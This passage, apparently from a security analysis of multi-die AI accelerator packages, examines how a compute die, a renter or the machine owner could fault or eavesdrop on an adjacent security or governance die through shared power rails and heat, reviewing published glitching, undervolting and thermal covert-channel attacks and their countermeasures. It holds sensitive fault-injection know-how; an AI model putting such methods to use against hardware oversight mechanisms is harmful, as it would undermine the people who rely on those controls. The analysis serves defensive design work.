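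The package can also make the attack harder. A separate regulator would keep most of the droop away from the security die, though some would still arrive through the ground. Yue and colleagues note that some chiplets, such as analogue ones, already require their own clean supplies. *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022) lists a critical register's distance from the nearest capacitors among the factors that affect the register's resistance to voltage faults. A manufacturer could also add a detector, such as the one in *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025), which caught glitches of 120 millivolts lasting 9 nanoseconds.

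A slower clock may be the easiest protection. At 500 megahertz instead of 1 gigahertz, the circuit in the example would have 1,100 picoseconds of slack and would still work if its delays doubled. Slowing the clock is more practical for a security die than for a compute die because a security die has little need for speed. However, memory cells and reset circuits can still fail at low voltage, whatever the clock speed.

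One die therefore seems most likely to cause a fault in another where a fast security die shares a power rail with a large compute die, and unlikely to do so where the security die is slow and has its own regulator. An experiment on a multi-die FPGA could test this fairly directly by placing the attacker on one die and an AES circuit on the adjacent die.

### Could software on an AI accelerator do it?

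The attackers in these experiments filled an FPGA with circuits designed to draw current. Someone who rents an accelerator can only run programs on it, but those programs can greatly change its power use. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) recorded the current of a GPU training a small language model. The current swung between almost zero and 25 to 30 amperes within milliseconds because the training paused to save its progress.

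In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) deliberately produced such swings on six Nvidia GPUs, using user programs without special privileges. They were studying threats to the electricity grid, not to neighbouring dies. The power rose and fell by 103 to 355 watts, at rates from 1.2 to 6 kilohertz. On the A100, a data-centre GPU, a modified training job reached 215 watts. If the chip ran at 0.8 volts, that would be about 270 amperes.

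These measurements show that software can cause a large change in current, but not how quickly the current changes on the die. Ji and colleagues measured the 12-volt supply lines, and the capacitors and regulators between those lines and the transistors smooth out fast changes. The swings also got smaller above a certain rate, because the GPU's power management and regulators could not keep up. The kilohertz swings are probably not the main danger. Ji and colleagues say a GPU's regulator holds the core voltage constant against changes up to tens of kilohertz, so a droop has to develop faster than that.

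There is good evidence that ordinary workloads cause fast voltage droops inside a chip. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that sudden changes in an AI workload excite resonances in the power delivery network and make the core voltage undershoot. *X-OPM* (2026), a study of on-chip power monitoring, cites research on resonance in GPUs, as well as two processors with built-in protection against droops. Mahmoud and colleagues cite automatically generated programs that stress a CPU enough to raise the minimum voltage it needs to work correctly.

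Power limits in the accelerator's firmware do not prevent these steps. Nvidia's H100 has a limit of 700 watts, which *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) describes as an approximate budget for sustained power. When consumption approaches the limit, the chip may lower its clock frequency. A program can abruptly raise power from idle to just under 700 watts without exceeding this budget. The operator may also miss the jump because, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, the standard monitoring tool takes readings far more slowly than the power changes.

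Whether such a step could be large enough depends on the package. In the earlier worked example, a rise of 100 amperes in 10 nanoseconds lowered the security die's voltage by 20 millivolts, or 2.5%. The zero-slack paths on the Cyclone V typically tolerated a 13% drop. A similar percentage drop from 0.8 volts would take a rise of about 500 amperes in the same 10 nanoseconds. The largest compute dies draw more than that in total, but these studies do not show that a program can switch on so much of a die so quickly. The capacitors would also normally soften the step.

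Timing is another obstacle. At 6 kilohertz, the fastest rate that Ji and colleagues reached, each high or low phase lasts 83 microseconds, enough for the AES circuit of Krautter and colleagues to complete about 185 encryptions. An attacker might be able to time a single step more precisely, but Ji and colleagues did not measure that. Hitting one round of AES or one instruction in a firmware check would be difficult. An RSA calculation that lasts milliseconds is a much easier target, and if the security die signs on request, the attacker knows roughly when the calculation begins.

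The compute die also has to survive its own droop. If both dies share a rail, the compute die's voltage usually falls at least as far as the security die's, because the compute die's current also flows through its private wiring. Making the compute die reliable under the worst normal workload therefore puts some limit on the droop at the security die, but it does not guarantee that the security die is safe. Some processors, such as IBM's POWER9, adjust their clock during a droop, which lets them survive a dip that would cause errors at a fixed clock speed. A security die without this feature could fail first. An attacker may also not care whether the compute die calculates correctly, as long as it keeps running.

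A program might not need to create a droop if it can change the regulator's settings. Mahmoud and colleagues review attacks in which software used a processor's own power management to lower the voltage or raise the clock. These attacks broke encryption and the protected environments that Intel and ARM processors provide for sensitive code. The attacker can maintain such a change for as long as they like, so they don't need a sharp current step or, for some targets, precise timing. A customer who rents an accelerator would not normally have this access, but the machine's owner or someone who has taken over its firmware might. If the security die draws power from the same regulator, an attacker who can lower the regulator's output is a more serious threat than one who can only run workloads.

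## What can heat carry between dies?

A separate regulator can steady a security die's voltage, but it does not block heat. Nearly all the power a die draws turns into heat, so one die can warm another through the shared lid even if they share no supply rail. Temperature changes far more slowly than voltage, which limits the information heat can carry.

### Why temperature smooths out fast activity

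*Thermal resistance*, R, is the temperature rise per watt of heat flowing along a path. *Thermal capacity*, C, is the energy in joules that warms a part by one degree. If a die starts to draw P more watts, its temperature after t seconds has risen by

ΔT = P·R·(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where τ = R·C

The *time constant* τ is how long the die takes to complete 63% of the rise.

A die with a thermal resistance of 0.5 °C per watt and a heat capacity of 0.1 joules per °C (illustrative values) has a time constant τ of 50 milliseconds. A program that draws an extra 10 watts warms it by 3.2 °C in the first 50 milliseconds and eventually by 5 °C. If the program instead alternates between running for a microsecond and pausing for a microsecond, the die settles at about 2.5 °C above its starting temperature. Its temperature then rises and falls by only 0.00005 °C, because the power stays 5 watts above or below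 its average for just a microsecond at a time.

A brief key-dependent change in power barely changes the die's temperature. In the earlier worked example, one bit of the key changed the security die's current by 10 milliamperes, and so its power by 8 milliwatts at 0.8 volts. If the difference lasts 10 nanoseconds, it warms the die by less than a billionth of a degree.

*The Temperature Side Channel and Heating Fault Attacks* (Hutter and Schmidt, 2013) describes the path from a chip to a thermometer as a filter that passes only slow changes, with an upper limit typically between a few hertz and tens of kilohertz. A real package has several time constants, because a small spot on a die warms much faster than the lid and the heat sink.

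### Stacked dies and dies under one lid

In *High Bandwidth Thermal Covert Channel in 3-D-Integrated Multicore Processors*, Dhananjay, Pavlidis and colleagues (2022) simulated how much one processor core heats another in a stack. When one core warmed by 10 °C, the core stacked directly against it warmed by 8 °C, compared with 2 °C for a neighboring core in a flat chip.

The flat chip in that simulation was a single piece of silicon, which conducts heat well. Between two separate dies, most of the heat has to travel either through the interposer or up into the lid, across it and back down. Short bursts of activity on one die therefore probably heat another die less than one would expect from the 2 °C result, though none of these studies measured this.

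Under sustained heating, a die that sheds its heat into the lid cannot stay cooler than the lid. If a large compute die raises the temperature of the lid over a security die by 20 °C, the security die also warms by about 20 °C, however little power it draws.

### Measured thermal channels

In the slowest thermal channel on FPGAs, the receiver uses the FPGA after the sender has finished with it. Tian and Szefer (2019) demonstrated this in *Temporal Thermal Covert Channels in Cloud FPGAs*, using Microsoft's Catapult servers at a computing centre in Texas. For each bit, the first user either left the FPGA idle or heated it with ring oscillators that filled up to 24% of its logic. The next user loaded a ring oscillator to measure the temperature, and could read every bit correctly after a gap of up to two minutes.

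Each bit took at least 4.6 minutes to send, including four minutes of heating. But a sender can heat many FPGAs at once. Tian and Szefer estimated that 128 FPGAs could send a 128-bit key in the same 4.6 minutes, for about $16 at Amazon's 2018 prices.

Their recordings also show that timing can help separate the effects of heat and voltage on a ring oscillator's readings. When the heater switched on, the count dropped immediately because the supply voltage fell, then drifted down for minutes as the chip warmed.

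A sender does not need special circuits. Trochatos, Etim and Szefer (2023), in *Security Evaluation of Thermal Covert-channels on SmartSSDs*, used a storage drive that has an FPGA in the same enclosure. Writing a lot of data warmed the storage chips, and ring oscillators in the FPGA could detect the warmth while the drive cooled, which took up to about ten minutes. The storage and the FPGA are separate chips, so the experiment provides little evidence about coupling inside one package.

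*Through Fabric* (Nassar, Gonzalez-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes a heat channel that needs no special circuits at either end. On a chip that combines processors with FPGA logic, a malicious program in a protected environment used an ordinary AES accelerator to heat the chip, and a program outside that environment read the built-in temperature sensor. The raw readings showed no obvious pattern until they were filtered at the sender's frequency. The channel carried 2 bits per second, and 1.9% of the 8,000 bits were wrong. Someone who rents an AI accelerator is in a similar position, although the sender and receiver in this experiment shared one die.

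### A faster channel in simulated stacks

Dhananjay and colleagues used their simulation to estimate how much faster a thermal channel could run in a stack. They modelled a four-core processor based on Intel's Haswell design, first as a flat chip and then as two layers of two cores. One core sent bits by starting and stopping an ordinary mathematical program. The receiving core read its own temperature sensor, which could register changes of 1 °C.

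| Study | Path | Evidence | Bits per second | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Szefer | One FPGA user to the next | Measured | 0.004 | None after gaps of up to 2 minutes |
| Nassar and colleagues | Protected program to ordinary program, same die | Measured | 2 | 1.9% |
| Dhananjay and colleagues | Neighbouring cores, flat chip | Simulated | 59 | Under 1% |
| Dhananjay and colleagues | Stacked cores | Simulated | 182–200 | Under 1% |

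The lower figure for stacked cores is for two dies with through-silicon vias. The higher one is for a chip whose two layers were so close together that they were at nearly the same temperature. Activity on one other core barely affected the stacked channels, but in the flat chip it kept the error rate at 3% or higher. A program that drew less power, but more steadily, sent data up to 25% faster, so a sender doesn't have to run suspiciously hot.

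These rates depend on favourable assumptions: the attacker controls programs on both cores, the two programs agree on the timing in advance, and the receiver can read its sensor every 5 milliseconds. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) reports that ordinary software gets between less than one temperature update per second and tens of GPU readings per second. At one bit per reading, such software could not receive anywhere near 200 bits per second. The simulated rate for the flat chip is also about 12 times the 5 bits per second that Dhananjay and colleagues cite from a real processor at a similar error rate. The comparison between flat and stacked chips is therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

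### What temperature reveals about a neighbour

Temperature can reveal which program is running even without a cooperating sender. Aaryan and Zhou tested this on a workstation with an Intel processor and an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. They ran eight workloads, including four neural networks, and collected the temperatures, clock frequencies and GPU power that any user could read. A classifier given 25 seconds of these readings identified the workload correctly 95.8% of the time. With temperature alone, it scored 0.73 on a scale where a perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.13.

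In a test with only the four neural networks, running another program on the GPU lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.58.

Temperature can also show which part of a chip is busy. *On Mitigation of Side-Channel Attacks in 3D ICs* (Knechtel and Sinanoglu, 2017) describes an attacker who sends a chip different inputs, finds the region that warms in response, and then monitors it. In the paper's example, a module checks a password and decrypts data only if the password is correct. Decryption produces more heat than the check, so the temperature could reveal a correct guess even if the module gives no answer. Knechtel and Sinanoglu did not carry out this attack.

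A security die would be hard to monitor this way. If signing a message takes an extra 100 milliwatts for 10 milliseconds, the die from the first example would warm by 0.01 °C, and a neighbouring die by even less. A sensor with 1 °C steps would almost never register the change, and the compute die's own temperature varies by far more. However, a sensor on the security die could easily detect when the compute die starts and finishes a long job.

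### Why keys are much harder

Hutter and Schmidt showed that the data a chip processes can affect its temperature. They opened the package of a small microcontroller, placed a thermometer against the silicon and had the chip copy the same byte repeatedly for ten seconds. After averaging 100 recordings for each value, they found that the temperature rose with the number of 1s in the byte. The chip was about 0.2 °C warmer when copying a byte with eight 1s than when copying a byte with none.

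A cipher does not normally repeat one value for seconds. An AES circuit that takes 100 nanoseconds per block encrypts 500,000 blocks in one 50-millisecond time constant, and the temperature reflects their average power. An attacker could request the same block repeatedly, so the average would depend on that block and the key. But even if the 8-milliwatt difference from the earlier example lasted indefinitely, it would warm the die by only 0.004 °C.

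RSA in software is easier to attack because each multiplication can last long enough to change the temperature measurably. In *Applying Thermal Side-Channel Attacks on Asymmetric Cryptography*, Aljuffri, Zwalua and colleagues (2021) recovered a complete RSA key from thermal recordings. They explain that heat from one operation carries over into the next, while the ambient temperature drifts. An attacker can reduce the carry-over by pausing the victim between operations or cooling it quickly, but a neighbouring die can't normally do either.

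Aljuffri and colleagues also describe an earlier thermal attack that recovered an AES key using a neural network. The network's training keys came from lists of common passwords, so the method may work less well on random keys. None of these studies recovered a key from the heat of a neighbouring die.

### Can heat help cause a fault?

Heat alone can cause errors that an attacker can exploit, but only at extreme temperatures. Hutter and Schmidt put a microcontroller rated for 125 °C on a hot plate. Most faults occurred between 152 and 158 °C, and above about 160 °C the chip stopped responding. In one 70-minute run they recorded 100 faults, 31 of which revealed the RSA key. A compute die would have to get about as hot to do this to its neighbour, and a processor's thermal protection normally slows or stops the processor well before then.

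Moderate heat is more likely to help a voltage attack. The circuit in the earlier fault example failed once a droop slowed it by more than 11%. If heat had already slowed it by 3%, a further slowdown of about 8% would be enough. In some modern chips that run at low voltage, however, transistors switch faster when warm, so heating the victim would make the attack harder.

*Precise Fault-Injections using Voltage and Temperature Manipulation for Differential Cryptanalysis* (Kumar, Jovanovic and Polian, 2014) reports circuit simulations of the PRINCE cipher under combined changes in voltage and temperature. At well-chosen pairs of values, about 0.1% of attempts caused an error where the attack needed one. A full attack would take an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 attempts. An attacker on a neighbouring die could not set either value so precisely.

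Heat might also interfere with a security die's safeguards. A glitch detector that measures gate delays responds to temperature as well as voltage, so one calibrated on a cool chip could miss a voltage droop or raise false alarms on a hot one. Heat could also bias the output of some random-number generators that rely on tiny timing variations in ring oscillators, making new keys easier to guess. Both risks are inferences from how the circuits work, and none of these studies tested either one between dies.

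### Thermal defences and what they cost

Placement is the simplest defence. In simulations by Dhananjay and colleagues, the channel's rate fell by 58 to 62% when the receiving core was moved so that it no longer overlapped the sender. Designers can likewise keep a security die out of the stack, but this takes more package area and requires longer connections.

Knechtel and Sinanoglu tried to weaken the link between activity and temperature in a two-die stack. Their design software arranges the circuit blocks, chooses their voltages and adds metal vias that carry only heat, so that the temperature map looks less like the power map. In simulations of six test circuits, the average correlation between the two maps fell from 0.351 to 0.324 in the die farther from the heat sink, but rose slightly in the other die, from 0.728 to 0.739. The changes raised power use by about 5%, lengthened the slowest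 signal paths by 10% and required 87% more voltage regions. These are large drawbacks for a small improvement, although they assumed a strong attacker who can read every sensor and wait for temperatures to settle.

Restricting sensor readings has less overhead, but it is easy to leave useful readings exposed. When Aaryan and Zhou added random noise to the temperature readings, their classifier worked about as well as before because it still had the clock frequencies and GPU power readings. Withholding the GPU power readings, rounding temperatures to 2 °C and allowing only one reading per second lowered its score only from 0.96 to 0.82. Because the cooling system needs accurate temperatures, they suggest giving it full readings and other software coarse or delayed ones. These restrictions don't affect a malicious die with its own sensor.

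Tian and Szefer recommend leaving an FPGA idle for about ten minutes to let heat from an earlier user dissipate. This would cost the provider about 28 cents in lost rent each time, at the 2018 price they quote. Nassar and colleagues propose delaying a program's requests to an accelerator for longer the more the program uses it, which disrupts the sender's timing but also slows legitimate programs that use the accelerator heavily.

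A chip can also hide its activity by generating extra heat. In *Thermal-aware 3D Design for Side-channel Information Leakage* (2025, first published in 2016), Gu, Stow and colleagues propose adding layers of heat-producing circuits to a stack. A controller switches them on when a sensitive block would otherwise cool down, and the sensors report only a combined temperature for several blocks. In simulation, this almost eliminated the correlation over time between activity and temperature. Knechtel and Sinanoglu object that the best results required the most extra heat, which a stack already has trouble shedding. A small security die would add much less heat, and it could draw constant power whether or not it was using its key.

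## What changes when the attacker owns the machine?

Someone who rents an accelerator can attack the die next to it only through the workload, because the provider controls everything else. The machine's owner can also choose the workload, and has many other ways to attack.

| | Customer who rents the machine | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Chooses it, within the provider's limits | Chooses it, or leaves the compute die idle |
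| Supply voltage and clock | Normally no access | Can change or replace any that come from outside the package |
| Cooling | No access | Can heat or chill the package |
| Failed attempts | Crashes may alert the provider | Can restart and try again indefinitely |
| Damage | Cannot replace hardware | Can afford to lose some units |
| Instruments | Only the sensors the provider exposes | Can attach anything |

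An owner can retry without limit, which makes even unreliable attacks practical. If only one attempt in 100,000 worked and each required a one-minute restart, an owner would need 69 days on average with one machine, or about a week with ten. A customer who crashed a rented accelerator every minute would probably lose access on the first day.

Extra machines speed up eavesdropping only if they share a key. As calculated earlier, 28 million signatures take almost eleven months at one per second. A hundred machines with the same key would produce that many in just over three days, but machines with separate keys would each still take almost eleven months.

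### A well-behaved compute die is not enough

An attacker who owns the machine can reach the shared supply rail from outside the package, so preventing misuse of the compute die does not make the supply safe. The manufacturer could limit how abruptly programs change the current, reject programs that resemble power attacks, and prevent software from accessing the voltage settings. These measures may stop a customer, but an owner can still send a bad voltage to the security die while the compute die is idle or running normally.

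An owner can also change the voltage much more than a program can. In the earlier worked example, a 100-ampere step on the compute die lowered the security die's voltage by only 2.5%, because the shared path had a very low impedance. That impedance doesn't limit an owner who controls the regulator. If they lower its output by 20%, the voltage falls by about 20% at every die on the rail.

### Voltage faults in Intel's enclaves

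Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run part of its code in an *enclave*, which the processor shields from all other software, including the operating system. Attackers broke this protection with software that lowered the processor's voltage. Intel responded with updates that disable software control of the voltage and let a remote party check that it is off. According to *PMFault* (2023), a study of how attackers can use management interfaces to cause faults in server CPUs or permanently disable them, these updates seemed to rule out undervolting Intel processors purely through software.

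In *VoltPillager*, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020) used hardware to get around the updates. The CPUs they tested request their core voltage from a regulator on the motherboard, which cannot verify where a request came from. Chen and colleagues built a device for about $30 that sends its own requests to the regulator. They used it to cause errors inside enclaves on machines with all of Intel's protections enabled, and recovered secret keys, including RSA keys. According to the *VoltPillager* website, Intel cannot simply remove the connection to the regulator, because the CPU's normal power management depends on it.

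Some of the errors affected basic operations. At low voltage, a value that the processor had just written to memory sometimes arrived too late for the next instruction, which used the old value. In a demonstration inside an enclave, this defeated a check that should have stopped a program from writing past its allotted memory. A governance die that compares a usage count with a limit would rely on the same kind of check.

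During these experiments, Chen and colleagues ruined one motherboard with an accidental short circuit and continued on other machines. They also kept one CPU cool because temperature affected their success rate. An owner can easily switch machines or cool a CPU, but a remote customer can't do either.

Intel received the report in March 2020. It replied in May that opening the case and tampering with the hardware were out of scope for SGX, and that it would not address the issue further. Many users had assumed that SGX protected against such tampering. Chen and colleagues cite cloud and software companies that advertised SGX as a defence against insiders or the infrastructure provider. They also note that Intel originally designed SGX partly for copy protection on customers' own computers, such as in early versions of Netflix's 4K video player. In that use, the enclave has to withstand attacks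 by the computer's owner, as a governance die must.

Chen and colleagues doubt that authenticating the requests would solve the problem, because an attacker could bypass the regulator's control circuit or replace the whole regulator. If the regulator were moved into the CPU package, the attacker would still control its input voltage. Their results show that these CPUs cannot guarantee correct calculations when an attacker controls the regulator. The results are weaker evidence about a separate security die, because the enclaves ran on the CPU's ordinary cores.

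### AMD's secure processor

The *secure processor* in AMD's CPUs is closer to a security die, with its own memory and firmware. It manages the keys for Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypts the memory of virtual machines so that the company running the server can't read its customers' data. It also signs *attestation reports*, which assure a customer that a genuine AMD processor is protecting their virtual machine.

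In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) attacked the secure processor during start-up. Before loading its firmware, the processor checks the public key that it will use to verify the firmware's signature. They disturbed the supply voltage through the external regulator until the processor accepted their own key, and it then ran firmware they had signed. The attack worked on server CPUs from all three generations that supported SEV at the time. The equipment cost about $42. They prepared one of the machines in under four hours, after which the equipment retried the attack automatically until it succeeded.

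The CPU's main cores did not cause the fault, so restricting the software they run would not have prevented it. Separate memory and firmware did not protect the secure processor either, because everything it loaded depended on that first check. The check's code is in read-only memory, which AMD can't update in CPUs it has already sold.

One successful attack could also endanger other machines. Buhren and Krachenfels extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker could buy a CPU, extract its key and use it to forge reports that help them access a virtual machine on another computer. For the newest generation, AMD had tied these keys to the firmware version so that an update would make stolen keys useless. But Buhren and Krachenfels extracted the secrets these keys are derived from, so they could calculate the valid key for every version. They suggest making the keys depend on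 the firmware's contents instead, so that an attacker's firmware could obtain only keys that nobody else trusts.

AMD acknowledged these findings in 2021 but gave no official statement. It responded more explicitly to a later attack involving some of the same researchers. In its August 2023 bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, AMD rated the problem as high severity. It also argued that the method works only on individual units with prolonged physical access, and that physical attacks are outside the threat model for the affected products. AMD believed that systems with an additional security controller could mitigate the attack, and recommended that computer makers look into this. However, an owner already has prolonged access to the machine, and an additional controller on the same board would need its own protection from that owner.

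### A voltage drop too fast for the alarms

These attacks on Intel and AMD processors cause errors in a running circuit. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Dumitru and colleagues (2025) instead halted a circuit while it still held secret data.

Logic gates need a higher voltage to switch than memory cells need to keep their contents. In the narrow range between these voltages, the logic and clock stop, but the registers keep their data. Many security chips have sensors that detect a falling voltage or a stopped clock and trigger a response, such as overwriting the keys. But the response also depends on logic gates, and if the voltage falls quickly enough, they stop before the response is complete. In one test, Mitard and colleagues confirmed that the sensor had detected the stopped clock, but the register that should have been overwritten still held its old value.

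The attacker can then take as long as necessary to read the frozen data. Mitard and colleagues scanned the back of the chip with an infrared laser, whose reflection depends on the stored bits. They also sent high-frequency signals into the power supply and measured the reflections, which depend slightly on what the registers contain.

The researchers tested AMD's Artix-7 and Kintex-7 FPGAs and Microchip's PolarFire SoC, and defeated the alarms on both companies' chips. They also ran OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, on one of the AMD FPGAs. Its alert handler, which can respond to threats by erasing keys or resetting the chip, failed to protect the key register.

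The attackers recovered one byte of the key through the power supply from the kind of AES circuit that OpenTitan uses. The circuit was masked by splitting each key byte into three random-looking shares, but the attackers read all three from the same frozen state and combined them. They first needed 20,000 recordings to learn how each bit affected the measurements. The result shows that masking can fail against this kind of attack, although recovering one byte is not the same as recovering a whole key.

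The attacker must physically possess the device and control its core supply. The AMD boards had no capacitors on that supply, and Mitard and colleagues removed most of those on the Microchip board. The attacker also needs a similar device to practise on and some knowledge of the victim's clock and design. Equipment for the laser method rents for a few hundred dollars an hour.

All of the key measurements were made on FPGAs, so they don't show that the attack breaks a finished OpenTitan chip. FPGAs have more internal capacitance than chips with fixed logic, which may make them more vulnerable. But some of the sensors that failed were fixed circuits, and memory cells in ordinary chips also keep their data at voltages too low for logic to work. Mitard and colleagues therefore think the problem extends beyond FPGAs, but they leave the comparison with fixed-logic chips to future work.

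### Fixes and vendor responses

Mitard and colleagues also developed a fix. Overwriting a register normally takes a clock tick, but many registers have a reset input that works without a clock, and the team found that this input still works at low voltage. Resetting every bit to 0 would briefly reveal how many bits had been 1, so their design stores each bit alongside its opposite and randomly chooses which of the two registers holds the real value. The fix stopped the attack on both companies' FPGAs. On a small AES circuit, the complete alarm system raised power use from 116 to 143 milliwatts and lowered the maximum clock speed from 197 to 151 megahertz, though an earlier version of the alarm had most of this overhead.

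The researchers informed AMD, Microchip and the OpenTitan project in June 2025. Microchip's September advisory, *Chypnosis* (2025), lists the PolarFire SoC as affected. AMD published its bulletin, *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, the same month. In it, AMD says it believes its Artix-7 and Kintex-7 chips are affected and that it is still investigating twelve other product lines, including the UltraScale+ families with several dies in one package. AMD recommends a clock monitor with a clockless reset for customers concerned about the attack, but has not confirmed that this works. The bulletin's last listed revision, in December 2025, changed only the references and the title of the research paper.

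Ruhr University Bochum says the fix suits FPGAs already in use, whose owners can load a new design. Adding the fix to a security die with fixed circuits would require new silicon, so the die's designer has to include the protection from the start.

AMD's bulletin lists no 2026 fix for Chypnosis, and the company still excludes some physical attacks from its threat model. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) excludes an attack through the back of its 7-series FPGAs. Like AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, it advises customers to maintain good physical security and keep systems closed except for authorised maintenance. That advice is reasonable if the owner wants to protect the machine, but it does not protect a governance die from an owner who attacks it.

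Some vendors treat voltage attacks as product vulnerabilities. Microchip's *SAMA5D44 Fault Injection Vulnerability* (2026) classifies a voltage-glitch attack on one of the company's processors as a failure of protection and rates its severity 7.3 out of 10. Anyone buying a security die therefore has to check which attackers the manufacturer promises it will resist.

### What the neighbouring die adds

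None of these attacks used one die against another. An owner can control both the board and the compute die, and can use the die to draw current and take measurements inside the package.

The compute die's main advantage over the board as a source of disturbance is at high frequencies. In the package model described earlier, the wiring between the board and the package capacitors has an impedance of about 13 milliohms at 100 megahertz, and the capacitors have about 0.9 milliohms, so a disturbance on the board reaches the capacitors at only about one-sixteenth of its strength. Current drawn by the compute die avoids this filtering because the die is on the package side of the wiring. At 100 kilohertz, the filtering has almost no effect.

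An owner therefore has more reason to use the compute die for brief disturbances than for long ones. But the attacks on Intel's and AMD's processors worked through ordinary regulators, so an attacker may not need a very brief disturbance.

A large die can also weaken the protection that capacitors provide against a sudden voltage drop. The package capacitors in the model hold 240 microfarads. If the external supply stopped, a security die drawing 0.1 amperes would lower their voltage by 0.1 volts in 240 microseconds. A compute die drawing 100 amperes from the same rail would do so in 0.24 microseconds. The designer of a security die therefore can't rely on package capacitors to hold up the voltage long enough for its alarms to respond, although none of the studies described here tested this between dies.

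The compute die is less useful as a sensor, because the signal from a key can be far smaller than one step of a time-to-digital converter. An owner can instead attach a sensitive amplifier and an oscilloscope to the board. The package wiring barely weakens a signal on its way to a probe, because the probe draws almost no current. The board's capacitors are a bigger obstacle, but an owner may be able to remove them, as Gnad and colleagues did in one version of their board-level attack.

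A processor's built-in meters can still reveal secrets. AMD describes research in which a hypervisor extracted bytes of an AES key from a virtual machine by reading the processor's power meter. AMD offers a setting that blocks access to this meter on newer SEV systems. However, the victim in that research ran on the processor being measured, and a small security die next to a large compute die would change such a reading far less.

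The compute die may be most useful to an owner for timing. The program that requests each signature can also trigger the external instruments to record or disturb the power supply, even if the compute die measures nothing.

Most owners would still find an external attack simpler. An owner who can reach the security die's supply from the board has little reason to begin with a difficult attack from the compute die. *SoK* estimates that equipment for voltage or clock glitching costs $50 to $600, compared with $4,000 to more than $10,000 for causing faults with electromagnetic pulses.

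Attacking through the compute die becomes more attractive if the security die's supply is hard to reach from the board, for instance because its regulator is inside the package. Electromagnetic pulses would remain an option because they do not need access to the supply, but they cost more. An owner who expects inspections might also prefer to attack through the compute die, because running a program leaves no marks on the board.

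## How well can a security die be isolated inside the package?

Moving a security die's regulator into the package makes the supply harder for an owner to reach from the board. It also puts a barrier between the security die and the compute die, which helps against attackers who never touch the board. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that place security functions in an *active interposer*, one with transistors as well as wires, and describes the result as physically isolated. Its three threat categories are attacks on the wiring between dies, attacks on the system that keeps cached copies of data consistent, and side channels in shared processor hardware. None of them covers a shared power supply, so a die can be isolated in the paper's sense and still leak through its supply.

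### Separate rails and ordinary regulators

A separate power rail needs its own bumps, vias, capacitors and regulator. A small die draws little current, so it needs few extra connections. If a security die draws 0.1 amperes through ten microbumps like those Sharma and colleagues modelled, the bumps have a combined resistance of about 3 milliohms and drop 0.3 millivolts. The regulator and its capacitors are likely to take up more room than the connections.

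An ordinary voltage regulator is better at shielding a chip from supply disturbances than at hiding the chip's activity. A *linear* regulator works like a resistor that adjusts itself to hold the output voltage steady. Nearly all its input current flows on to the chip it powers, so the input current rises and falls with that chip's activity. *Power Analysis Based Side Channel Attack* (2018) describes a test in which an ordinary regulator powered a microcontroller. The regulator did not change the shape of the power recordings, and 50 of them were more than enough to find the key.

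A *switching* regulator draws current in pulses and smooths them with an inductor and a capacitor. This blurs fast changes, but the average input current still follows the load. *Blindsight* (2018) describes a test chip with such a regulator built in. The chip still needed an external regulator to lower the board's voltage to a level it could accept, and processors with built-in regulators need one too. So two dies with separate regulators can still share a supply one stage upstream.

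The dies may also share a ground. In *Chip-Package System Level Countermeasure Methodologies against Side-Channel Leakage Problems*, a Kobe University thesis, Monta (2024) explains that power domains on one chip commonly share a ground through the silicon itself. In a stack of four chips built at Kobe, each chip regulated its own supply voltage, but all four used one ground. While a cryptographic circuit ran, an on-chip monitor with steps of 0.73 millivolts showed the supply voltage on the lowest chip fluctuating visibly, while the ground stayed close to its nominal value. A ground this steady would probably not carry a droop large enough to cause a fault, but it could still carry the key-dependent signal from the earlier worked example, which was a few microvolts and so far smaller than one monitor step. A completely separate ground is hard to provide because data wires between two dies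 normally need a common reference voltage.

### Circuits that hide the current

To protect a key, the circuit between the cipher and its supply has to stop the input current from following the cipher's activity. Sen and Ghosh (2024), in *Circuit-Level Techniques for Side-Channel Attack Resilience*, explain the main designs:

- *Switched capacitors* charge from the supply, disconnect from it and then power the cipher. Before they reconnect, they discharge to a fixed voltage, so the next charging current does not reveal how much the cipher used.
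- *Modified switching regulators* change the shape and timing of the signal but do not weaken it much. If the inductor is outside the chip, an attacker can bypass the protection by probing the supply between the regulator and the cipher.
- *Randomised linear regulators* vary their own clock and target voltage. Most of the protection comes from this randomness, because the regulator's basic job is to make the input current match the load.
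- *Constant-current circuits* always draw slightly more than the cipher needs on average, and a second path beside the cipher drains the excess.

*A Digital Cascoded Signature Attenuation Countermeasure with Intelligent Malicious Voltage Drop Attack* (Ghosh, Seo and colleagues, 2022) compares results from test chips running AES. "More than" means the attack had not found the key when the researchers stopped.

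| Circuit | Traces needed | Gain over the unprotected cipher | Extra area | Extra power | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched capacitors | More than 10 million | 2,500 times | 33% | 20% | 50% |
| Switching regulator | More than 100,000 | 20 times | 1%, without the regulator | 5%, without the regulator | 3% |
| Randomised linear regulator | 8 million | 4,210 times | 37%, without capacitors | 32% | 10% |
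| Constant current, analogue | More than 1 billion | 125,000 times | 37% | 50% | None |
| Constant current, mostly digital | More than 200 million | More than 87,000 times | 35% | 50% | None |

The gains are a better guide than the absolute numbers, which depend heavily on the measuring equipment. Sen and Ghosh note that sensing the current with a 10-ohm resistor instead of a 0.1-ohm one can change the number of traces 10,000-fold.

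The constant-current circuits protect so well because the number of traces an attack needs grows with the square of the attenuation. In simulation, Ghosh and colleagues' mostly digital version weakened the key-dependent current about 343-fold, which should multiply the number of traces needed by about 118,000.

Attacks on the real chip through its supply pins and with an electromagnetic probe both failed to reveal the key in 200 million traces. A neighbouring die would sense the same weakened current through a shared supply, so the gain in protection should be similar, although this was not tested. An attacker with an ideal sensor on an idle compute die, who needed 2,800 traces in the earlier example, would then need more than 240 million.

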